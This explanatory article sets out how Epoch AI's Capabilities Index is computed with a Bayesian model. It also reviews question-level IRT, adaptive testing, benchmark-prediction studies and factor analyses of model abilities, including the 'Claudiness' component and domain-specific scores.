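Epoch AI published a new method for computing the ECI on 4 November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives the method's advantages as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

In the September table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap. Although o3 is probably better, the intervals don't give the probability that it is, so a direct comparison is useful.

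A Bayesian fit starts from priors, which describe how plausible each value is before considering the scores. It then weights every combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes by how probable the observed scores would be if that combination were true. This gives a range of plausible values for every number in the formula and shows how these numbers vary together.

### Noise in the scores

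To say how probable a score is, the fit needs a model of the noise around the expected score. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, and gives each benchmark its own noise level σ. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation of the actual score is:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

The standard deviation equals σ at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards both ends of the range. With σ = 0.1, it is 10 percentage points at 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2.8 points at 98%. Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight at 98% as at 50%, though it is nearly two standard deviations at 98% and only half of one at 50%.

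The beta distribution has two parameters, which Epoch AI sets to μκ and (1 − μ)κ, where κ = (1 − 4σ²) ÷ (4σ²). Its variance is μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1). Since κ + 1 equals 1 ÷ (4σ²), the variance is 4σ²μ(1 − μ), and its square root is the standard deviation above. For σ = 0.1, κ is 24, so the spread is the same as for the share of right answers on a test of 25 independent questions.

The noise level σ covers luck on individual questions, differences between harnesses, and any special strength or weakness of a model that a single capability number leaves out. A benchmark with thousands of questions can therefore still have a high σ.

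We can combine the noise with the slope to estimate how precisely one score locates a model. Near an expected score μ, each extra point of capability raises the score by slope × μ(1 − μ). Dividing the standard deviation by this rate gives the uncertainty in ECI points:

uncertainty ≈ 2σ ÷ (slope × √(μ(1 − μ)))

The table applies this to Epoch AI's two benchmarks, assuming that σ = 0.1 for both and that their difficulties and slopes are known exactly.

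| Model's ECI | WeirdML: expected score | WeirdML: uncertainty | ARC-AGI: expected score | ARC-AGI: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 5 points | 48% | 2 points |
| 160 | 76% | 6 points | 96% | 5 points |
| 170 | 88% | 8 points | 99% | 13 points |

An ARC-AGI score is much more informative than a WeirdML score for a model at 145, but WeirdML is the better test for a model at 170 because its shallow curve hasn't yet flattened out. The fit accounts for this automatically, so each benchmark has the most influence on the scores of models near its own difficulty.

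### Which models qualify, and what happens to perfect scores

The new version has a stricter inclusion rule: a model needs at least four normalized scores between 0.1 and 0.9. A model that meets this condition keeps all its scores, including those close to 0 or 1. For example, Ho and colleagues, who only required results on four benchmarks, would have included a model with seven scores above 95% and three near 60%, but the new rule excludes it. This makes sense given the table above, since a score of 99% is compatible with a wide range of capabilities. However, Epoch AI can't score a new leading model until it has results on at least four benchmarks that the model hasn't saturated.

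A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces scores below 0.001 with 0.001 and scores above 0.999 with 0.999. Two weeks after the new method came out, Tim H (2026) objected to the effect of this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

The beta distribution makes the objection plausible. Suppose a model gets a perfect score on a benchmark with σ = 0.1. That result favours an expected score of 98% over one of 90%. If Epoch AI clipped scores at 0.9999 instead of 0.999, this evidence would become about 83 times stronger, although the model's result is the same. The model's estimated capability would then tend to rise, by an amount that depends on its other scores and on the benchmark's noise level, which the fit would also re-estimate. The cutoff could matter most for the leading models, because they get the most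 perfect scores.

### The priors

Epoch AI runs the fit on a "raw" scale and converts the results to ECI points afterwards. It uses these priors on the raw scale:

| Quantity | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty | Uniform from −50 to 50 | All difficulties add up to 0 |
| Slope | Log-normal around 1, with a spread learned from the data | All slopes multiply to 1 |
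| Noise level σ | Log-normal around a median learned from the data, with a learned spread | Between 0 and 0.5 |

The constraints on difficulty and slope fix the scale's zero and unit without giving any single benchmark the special role that Winogrande had in the first version. A log-normal distribution covers only positive numbers, so it also rules out the upside-down scale with negative slopes.

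The priors on capability and difficulty are so wide that they should rarely matter. If a typical benchmark had a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale, one raw unit would be ten ECI points, and the prior would cover a range of 1,000 points. All values within that range start out equally plausible, so the prior doesn't pull capabilities towards zero as the L2 penalty did.

The priors on slope and noise have more influence, because each benchmark's values depend partly on those of the others. If a new benchmark has only a few scores, the fit pulls its slope toward the slopes of other benchmarks. This pull weakens as results accumulate. Its strength also depends on how much slopes vary across benchmarks, which the fit estimates from the data. Epoch AI's prior for this spread is centred on 0.5, which would put 90% of slopes between about 0.4 and 2.3 times the typical one. Its prior for the median noise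 level is centred on 0.1.

### From draws to credible intervals

The combined distribution of all these numbers has no simple formula, so Epoch AI uses a sampler, a program that takes thousands of random draws from it. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels that could plausibly have produced the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the assumptions of the fit are right, the model's capability has a 90% probability of lying in this interval.

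Capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the draws. For example, a draw with a higher difficulty for a benchmark tends to have higher capabilities for the models that took it. These correlations slow the sampler down, and with its default settings it needed about 12,000 draws in each of four separate runs. Epoch AI now first estimates the correlations in a short pilot run, after which 1,000 draws per run are normally enough. If the runs disagree or the sampler has numerical problems, Epoch AI repeats the fit with more draws. These checks test only the sampling, so a fit could pass them even if the logistic curve were the wrong shape.

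Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exactly 130 and GPT-5 to exactly 150. The two anchors therefore have no uncertainty on this scale, but this doesn't mean that Epoch AI knows more about them than about other models. Any uncertainty about the distance between them shows up in the other models' intervals.

In an example with two invented models, P and Q, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0 on the raw scale, P scores 4.4 and Q scores 4.2 in all three draws. Only GPT-5's score differs between draws.

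| GPT-5 on the raw scale | P's ECI | Q's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 179 | 177 |
| 2.0 | 174 | 172 |
| 2.2 | 170 | 168 |

P's raw capability is the same in all three draws, but its ECI ranges from 170 to 179. The further a model is above GPT-5, the more its ECI varies between draws. For this reason alone, the next generation of leading models will tend to have wider intervals, unless better data allow a more precise estimate of the distance between the anchors.

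P and Q also have almost completely overlapping ranges, yet P is ahead in every draw. Comparing two published intervals can therefore make a clear difference look like a near-tie. Counting the share of draws in which one model beats the other is better, and the Bayesian method makes this possible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

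These probabilities still depend on the fit's assumptions, one of which is that the noise in each score is independent of the noise in every other score. If a developer's models do better than expected on all coding benchmarks, for instance, the errors in those scores will be correlated, and the intervals will probably be too narrow.

### Current scores, and the effect of the new method

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart and colleagues reported two days later that it had set a record of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, which is 5 points lower. For comparison, the first four models in the September table (o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) had 90% intervals about 3 to 5 points wide under the old method.

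According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since become one of the top two models, along with Fable 5.2. Hong gave these two and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the organisation's standard for an employee. ECI scores could not have shown this in advance because the index has no human baseline.

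Bogaart and colleagues say that the change of method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and that it didn't notably change any frontier model's score. One point is small compared with the 20 points between the anchors, but it is half the gap between neighbouring models at the top of the mid-September ranking. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) put Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 at that time, under the old method.

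Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November. The new method probably accounts for some of this, but new data can also change a score. Because Epoch AI fits all the results together, a model's score can change when other models are tested, even if that model isn't retested. Fable 5.2 is five points ahead of Astra's November score and eight ahead of its September score, but only the five-point lead compares scores from the same version of the index.

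## What changes when the fit uses single questions instead of benchmark averages?

The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question and a model's average score as a partly correct answer to it. Researchers who have the individual answers can instead give each question its own column in the score matrix, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. They can then estimate each question's difficulty and choose the most informative questions to test a new model.

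### What an average hides

Imagine two benchmarks with five questions each, all with a slope of 1. On the narrow benchmark, every question has a difficulty of 0. On the wide one, the difficulties are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The expected scores are:

| Model's capability | Narrow benchmark | Wide benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| −2 | 12% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 70% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% |

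A model with a capability of 0 scores 50% on both benchmarks, so its averages don show that they differ. Stronger and weaker models do score differently on the two, but a fit to averages can only account for this through the slope. The logistic curve through the wide benchmark's scores at −2, 0 and 2 has a slope of 0.41, although every question on it has a slope of 1. Five equally hard questions with slopes of 0.41 would give the same three scores. From the averages alone, we can't tell whether a shallow curve comes from a wide range of difficulty or from questions that separate models poorly.

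The fitted curve also has slightly the wrong shape, because an average of logistic curves with different difficulties isn't logistic. At a capability of −8, the fitted curve gives an expected score of 3.5% instead of the true 0.4%. Using it to convert a score of 0.4% back into a capability would give about −13 instead of −8.

A benchmark's average score also depends on its mix of topics. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions, about 78% of which are outside STEM. Roughly 22% of the top 50 models on STEM questions were not in the top 50 by overall score.

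### The model for right and wrong answers

The standard question-level fit is the two-parameter IRT model, which gives each question a difficulty and a slope. It uses the same logistic formula as the benchmark fits, but the result is the probability of a right answer instead of an expected score. Fitting the model means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

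A right answer to a hard question doesn't automatically count for more in this model. Once we know the difficulties and slopes, a model's best-fitting capability is the one that satisfies this equation, where an answer is 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

sum over questions of slope × (answer − probability of a right answer) = 0

A model's answers affect its estimated capability only through the total slope of the questions it got right. If all slopes are equal, two models that took the same questions and got the same number right have the same estimated capability, whichever questions they solved. Individual answers therefore help most when slopes differ, when models took different questions, or when one capability isn't enough to describe a model.

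*EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logistic curve with a graph to make hard questions count for more. Each question divides its difficulty score equally among the models that solved it, and each model divides its competency score equally among the questions it failed. Repeating this, with a small share of the scores spread evenly in every round, leads to a single stable solution. The method resembles PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them.

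One fit to single questions covered 30 models and 35,550 questions. It ranked Qwen2-0.5B, which answered 20% of the questions correctly, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which answered 30% correctly, because Qwen2-0.5B solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. This ranking may not be an improvement, because many of the questions were multiple-choice, and a weak model that always picks an option will get some of the hardest ones right by guessing.

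The graph's difficulty estimates agreed with the consensus of human judges 90% of the time, compared with 50–53% for three IRT fits. The IRT figures are suspiciously low. When every model has answered every question, the simplest IRT model, with equal slopes, orders questions by how many models got them right, so it should do about as well as a ranking by failure rate. But it scored 50%, while a baseline called "Simple Rank" scored 63%. If Simple Rank orders questions by failure rate, the IRT fits may be faulty.

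The multidimensional form of IRT gives each model several abilities and each question a weight for each ability:

probability of a right answer = logistic(slope × (weights · abilities − difficulty))

Suppose model X has abilities of 2 in mathematics and 0 in reading, and model Y has the reverse. A pure mathematics question has weights of 1 and 0. If its difficulty and slope are both 1, X has a 73% chance of solving it and Y has a 27% chance. On a question with the same difficulty and slope but weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both have a 50% chance. A fit with a single capability would give X and Y the same score on a balanced test, so it would miss the difference between them on the mathematics question. In a real fit the abilities have no names, and researchers have to interpret each one by looking at the questions where its weight is high.

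### How well can a fit estimate a single question?

The price of this detail is that each model contributes only one right or wrong answer to the estimates for a question. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks using just 12 models. They estimated four numbers for every question by adding a guessing rate and a ceiling, the highest success rate that even a very strong model would reach:

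probability = guessing rate + (ceiling − guessing rate) × logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

When neural networks estimated the parameters, the formula correctly predicted 80% of the answers left out of the fit. With standard estimation methods, the same formula predicted 71–72%. An earlier neural method with only one parameter per question also reached almost 80%, so the extra parameters probably contributed little to the predictions.

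Zhou and colleagues also refitted random subsets of the questions. The new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. But every subset used the same 12 models, so these correlations don't show whether the difficulties would be similar with 12 other models.

Zhou and colleagues estimated the hardest questions at about 1.0 and the best models above 3.0, and concluded that existing benchmarks were too easy for the best models. Part of that gap may come from the formula. When strong models fail a question, the fit can give it a low ceiling instead of a high difficulty, and 12 answers are too few to tell these apart. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond were among the three hardest benchmarks and also had the two lowest average ceilings. Zhou and colleagues took the low ceilings as a sign of flawed questions. But Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because it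 no longer separated the leading models, which suggests that many of its questions were hard for the models in the study rather than unanswerable.

More models make the estimates much more repeatable. Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models into random halves and fitted each half separately, and the two sets of question difficulties correlated at 0.992. However, the 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so many models in one half are very similar to models in the other. The two sets of difficulties would therefore tend to agree even if other questions were hard for quite different models.

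Even a well-estimated difficulty may apply only to one version of a question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty rankings of the same questions translated into different languages. With the two-parameter model, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47 on MMLU and 0.48 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Choosing questions one at a time

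Once researchers have question difficulties, they can test a new model with far fewer questions. The average score on a small sample is often unreliable because it depends on how hard the sampled questions are, as Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. IRT can correct for this. It also allows adaptive testing, in which the evaluator picks each question based on the answers so far. Truong and colleagues have built this into HELM, an evaluation framework. In experiments on 22 benchmarks and 183 models, they found their approach more reliable and efficient than common practice.

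To choose the next question, the evaluator calculates how much information each one would give. In the two-parameter model, this is the Fisher information:

information = slope² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimated chance of answering a question correctly. A question gives the most information about the model's capability when p is 50%. With a slope of 1, the information is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.02 at 98%, so an evaluator needs about 13 questions at 98% to learn as much as from one at 50%. The uncertainty in the capability estimate shrinks as the information from each question adds up.

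Simple addition assumes that the answers are independent once we know the model's capability. This is often false for real questions. Paquin and Jain point out that MMLU questions on the same subject share a topic, format and source. They put the effective sample size for their analysis of question difficulty closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions.

### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 answers

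Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive selection on a larger scale in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They built a dataset called WILD with the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 questions. The questions come from 27 existing datasets, divided into 163 tasks, such as single subjects from MMLU. Every model answered every question through the same evaluation harness, so no answers are missing and harness differences don't affect comparisons between models.

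Their fit has three abilities. One is a general ability that counts fully on every question, while the other two have separate weights for each question:

probability = logistic(slope × (general ability + weights · other abilities − difficulty))

The fitting procedure also rewards good predictions from the general ability alone, which keeps the estimates steadier when a model has answered few questions.

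In each of 20 rounds, Krumdick and colleagues drew 55 models at random for the fit and used the other 10 for testing. The method's starting estimate for each test model was the average abilities of the 55. It then chose the question from 16 tasks whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions on the other tasks. After each answer, it updated its estimate of the model's abilities and chose again. Finally, it predicted the model's accuracy on 112 tasks from which the model had answered no questions.

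The mean absolute error on these 112 tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. Part of the remaining error is noise in the target, because Krumdick and colleagues measured accuracy on each task with only 128 questions. If a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, its measured accuracy will typically be about 3.5 points off.

With 16 questions, an adaptive test with a single ability did about as well as the multidimensional fit, so the extra abilities don't explain why 16 questions were enough. By 128 questions, the multidimensional fit had a lower error on every task. When the aim was only to predict the rest of one task from a few of its questions, the two methods had nearly equal errors after 16 questions (5.4 and 5.5 points), compared with 8.5 points for a smoothed average of the model's answers.

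Questions also vary greatly in cost. With GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables from BIG-Bench Extra Hard costs 60 times as much as one about world religions from MMLU. When Krumdick and colleagues chose questions by their information per expected token, the test needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to get its error below 7 points. Picking the cheapest questions worked much worse because they weren't informative enough.

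### What "held out" meant

The 112 tasks were new only to the test models. All 55 models in the fit had answered every question in them, so the questions' difficulties, slopes and weights were already known, and the method used these parameters to decide which questions to ask. This is closer to filling in the missing cells of a matrix in which most rows are complete than to "extrapolation", the term Krumdick and colleagues use.

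Krumdick and colleagues also split the tasks and models at random, so the held-out tasks were not harder, nor the held-out models stronger, than those in the fit, except by chance. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis. In a small extra check, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose questions from eight tasks to predict eight others. They saw no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned before answering. But the eight target tasks included older benchmarks such as GSM8K and PIQA, so this wasn't a test on harder tasks either.

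If all 55 models had failed a question, the fit couldn't estimate its difficulty, so the method predicted that the new model would fail it too. This is sensible for a model similar to those 55, but a much stronger model might answer some of these questions correctly, and the method would miss that improvement.

For an entirely new task, there are no answers yet from which to estimate how difficult the questions are. Researchers could instead predict difficulty from the questions' wording, but this worked poorly on MMLU. Paquin and Jain predicted it from the text of each question and its answer options, using a small language encoder, which turns text into numbers. The predictions accounted for about 13% of the variation in difficulty, slightly less than the question's subject alone did. A stronger language model might do better.

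### Models better than any in the fit

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested predictions for stronger models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions. In the first test, the models used in the fit and the new models were random draws from the same group. In the second, the fit used the bottom 50% of models and the new models were the top 30%, so every new model was better than any in the fit.

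The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods. The two IRT methods come from *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which uses earlier models' answers to a whole benchmark to choose a small set of its questions.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
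| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| IRT combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression was the best of these five for similar models and by far the worst for stronger ones. It learns how weak models' answers to the sampled questions relate to their full scores, and this relation evidently doesn't hold for stronger models. Asking four times as many questions barely helped.

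The IRT methods held up much better, but they no longer beat a plain average of the new model's own answers. They did slightly worse than that average with 50 questions and fell further behind with 200. So what these methods had learned from weaker models made their estimates for stronger models worse on average.

The one method that still beat the plain average uses other models' answers only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a new model gets 60% on 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. A regression on the other models' answers predicts 62% for those 50 questions and 57% for the remaining 950, so the sample was probably too easy. The corrected estimate is 60 + 0.95 × (57 − 62), or about 55%. If the predictions are poor, the new model's actual answers still keep the estimate close to the truth. For stronger models, the gain was only 0.6 points with 50 questions and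 almost nothing with 200. Doubling the random sample to 100 questions helped more, cutting the plain average's error for these models to 3.1 points, lower than any method reached with 50 questions.

These tests were easier than WILD in one respect, because the new model had always answered some questions from the same benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on other tasks, but for models of similar strength. Neither study predicted how stronger models would do on harder tasks those models hadn't yet tried.

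### Why averages are still in use

Question-level fits need a record of which questions each model got right, and that record often isn't public. Epoch AI takes many of its scores from developers' reports and leaderboards, which usually give one number per benchmark. To fit single questions across all its models and benchmarks, it would have to rerun many of the evaluations, including some on models that are no longer available.

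The existing question-level datasets have other gaps. According to Krumdick and colleagues, the Open LLM Leaderboard covers thousands of models, but most are adaptations of a small set of base models, while HELM has many tasks but lacks answers from many models. They had to collect about 7.1 million answers to fill the WILD matrix, but its strongest models are still from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. WILD also consists mainly of short tasks with clear right answers, so it has little data on the long agent tasks that evaluators now use to separate the leading models.

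Newer methods try to work with less complete records. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts scores from stored answers even when the models answered different questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores on 133 benchmarks from the available benchmark scores, without using individual answers.

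## Can one number describe what a model can do?

A single capability number works well if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything else. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated in this way. Psychologists study the pattern with factor analysis, which looks for unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations. In 2023 Ilić looked for such factors in language models and found only one, a general factor.

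To check the fit behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those implied by its estimated capability. R², the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. This is further evidence that strengths on different benchmarks are related, because a single number per model couldn't otherwise fit the scores this well.

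These figures describe scores that the fit had already used. More impressively, the index also predicts METR's time horizon, which was outside its matrix, with an R² of 0.85. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from single benchmarks instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had a negative R², so guessing the average time horizon for every model would have worked better. Six benchmarks predicted time horizons better than the index did, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

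### How scale can look like a general ability

A dominant factor can appear even if no single ability produces the scores. Newer models usually have more training compute and better data than older ones, so they score higher on most benchmarks. The factor may then reflect a model's size and release date.

Take two unrelated skills, translating Welsh and solving equations. Among models trained with the same compute, skill at one has no connection with skill at the other. But every tenfold increase in compute raises both by one point:

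skill = log₁₀(compute) + individual part

The individual parts are independent and have a standard deviation of one point. If V is the variance of log₁₀(compute) across the models, the correlation between the two skills is V ÷ (V + 1). For n such skills with a correlation of r between each pair, the first principal component explains (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n of the variation.

| Standard deviation of log₁₀(compute) | Correlation between skills | First component's share, two skills | First component's share, ten skills |
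|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 55% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |

The skills are equally unrelated in all three rows, and only the range of models differs. The 82% in the first row is close to the share Ruan and colleagues found for the first of their three components, in models that varied widely in size. So we can't tell from a share that large whether the models have a general ability.

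R² has the same weakness. Suppose a fit's predictions are typically off by 10 points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 1 − 10²/20², or 0.75. Among models of more similar strength, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the same errors give an R² of only 0.31. Even the match with time horizons may be due in large part to both measures having risen over time.

Kearns argues that this problem affects the published factor analyses of language models. Human populations have no scaling laws, so psychologists can reasonably fit factors without a term for size. In language models, size predicts performance so strongly that the estimated capabilities are largely proxies for the number of parameters. Kearns makes the same objection to the first component in observational scaling laws.

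If larger models are better at everything, an index that tracks size will still fill in missing scores correctly, as long as models keep improving in the same way. But if a developer improves a model's Welsh with better Welsh data and no extra compute, the index rises and wrongly predicts higher scores on equations too.

### Three factors, or "Claudiness"

A factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict with Ilić's single-factor result partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can only reveal the structure of intelligence if the tests cover most of its relevant aspects, because a skill that nobody tests can't show up as a factor. Psychologists needed decades to build such a set of tests for humans, and AI systems may need a different one.

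The ECI's own data cover a wider range of tests, including agent tasks and vision. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to these data, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so the component looks like a measure of general capability.

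The second component contrasted two groups of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by agents | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
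| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so "similarity to OpenAI's models" would be an equally accurate name.

The evidence for this dimension is modest. The second component was only slightly larger than the one random data would produce, and the remaining components were no larger than noise. Many scores were also missing, and the analysis estimated each from the five most similar models. This could blur real differences between models, or make Claude models look more alike than they are if their missing scores were estimated mostly from other Claude models.

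But the ECI's residuals (the differences between actual and expected scores) show a similar split. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images. They also say that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity.

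Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

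The history of AI has examples of each. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict text, beat specialized systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents and coding apparently didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which may be stronger evidence, though they might do this even if training in one field helped in others.

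A direct test would be to give models an unusual benchmark that developers hadn't trained them for, and see whether the general component predicts their scores. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

### Separate scores for mathematics and software

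Epoch AI now also publishes scores for individual fields. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed from the general fit and refits each model's capability using only its scores in one field, such as mathematics. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in that field. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

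Scores for a single domain can rank models differently from the general index. In Epoch AI's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164. Astra's Math-ECI was 170, a record at the time, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

A three-point difference between two models could be noise, especially when the scores are based on only a few benchmarks. A pattern across a whole model family is more convincing. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude, including recent ones, have done better at software than their general scores would imply. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had Math-ECIs within one point of their general scores, while earlier models had larger gaps. A model family's profile can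 evidently change, so an analyst can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

Domain scores don't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software. Suppose mathematical ability M rises by two points for every point of general capability C, so that M = 2C. A mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 300 on the M scale and a slope of 0.1. Its expected score is:

logistic(0.1 × (M − 300)) = logistic(0.2 × (C − 150))

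The general fit's only measure of ability is C, so it gives the benchmark a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. When the second fit uses those values to estimate mathematical ability, it recovers C instead of M, because the general fit has already accounted for the faster progress in mathematics with a steeper slope. Epoch AI warns that for this reason the domain scores can't be used to compare long-term progress, though they can reveal a sudden jump in one field.

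Epoch AI also sets its anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, to 130 and 150 on the domain scales, so neither can appear stronger in one field than in another. This is a problem because, in the principal component analysis, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most Claude-like models and GPT-5 was the least.

Suppose that, on a scale without this adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 128 in mathematics and GPT-5 scored 152. Epoch AI's scaling would move them to 130 and 150, reducing the gap from 24 points to 20. A third model with a general score of 160 and an unadjusted mathematics score of 164 would get a Math-ECI of 130 + 20 × (164 − 128) ÷ 24, or 160, which would hide its relative strength in mathematics. The scaling doesn't change the order of models within a field, but a gap of a few points between a model's general and domain scores may partly reflect the anchors.

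### Do more abilities give better predictions?

Adding abilities to a statistical model almost always improves its fit to the scores used to fit it, even if the extra abilities only describe noise. The second principal component and the residuals show a pattern in existing scores, but neither analysis included a test of whether the pattern helps predict new scores.

Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" to separate ability from size. Size affects a model's capabilities, and the capabilities in turn affect its scores, with some measurement error:

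size → capabilities → scores + error

Ordinary factor models include the second step but leave out model size. Observational scaling laws include size or compute, but they extract capabilities with principal components, which treat none of the variation as measurement error. If one benchmark has faulty answer keys, some of the noise can end up in the extracted capabilities. Kearns argues that this makes the capabilities hard to interpret and too closely tailored to the benchmarks used.

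Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The structured model did better than factor models on fit measures that penalize extra parameters, and it no longer had a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for size. This comparison didn't test predictions for new data. The structured model also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. But it treats both size and measurement error differently from those laws, so the gain doesn't show that having more abilities helped.

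A four-ability version of the ECI from August 2026 tests the number of abilities more directly. Its developers wanted to put humans on the same scale as models, and one ability wasn't enough. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on the specialist science questions in GPQA. Many models do the opposite, and a single ranking can't put humans above those models on ARC-AGI and below them on GPQA.

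The four-ability version applies multidimensional IRT to both models and groups of humans, and lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but that fit never settled on a solution. They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each:

- Fluid intelligence: abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI and VPCT.
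- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: GPQA, FrontierMath, and questions on hazardous chemistry and biology.
- Agentic capabilities: long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.
- Legacy question answering: older tests, such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ.

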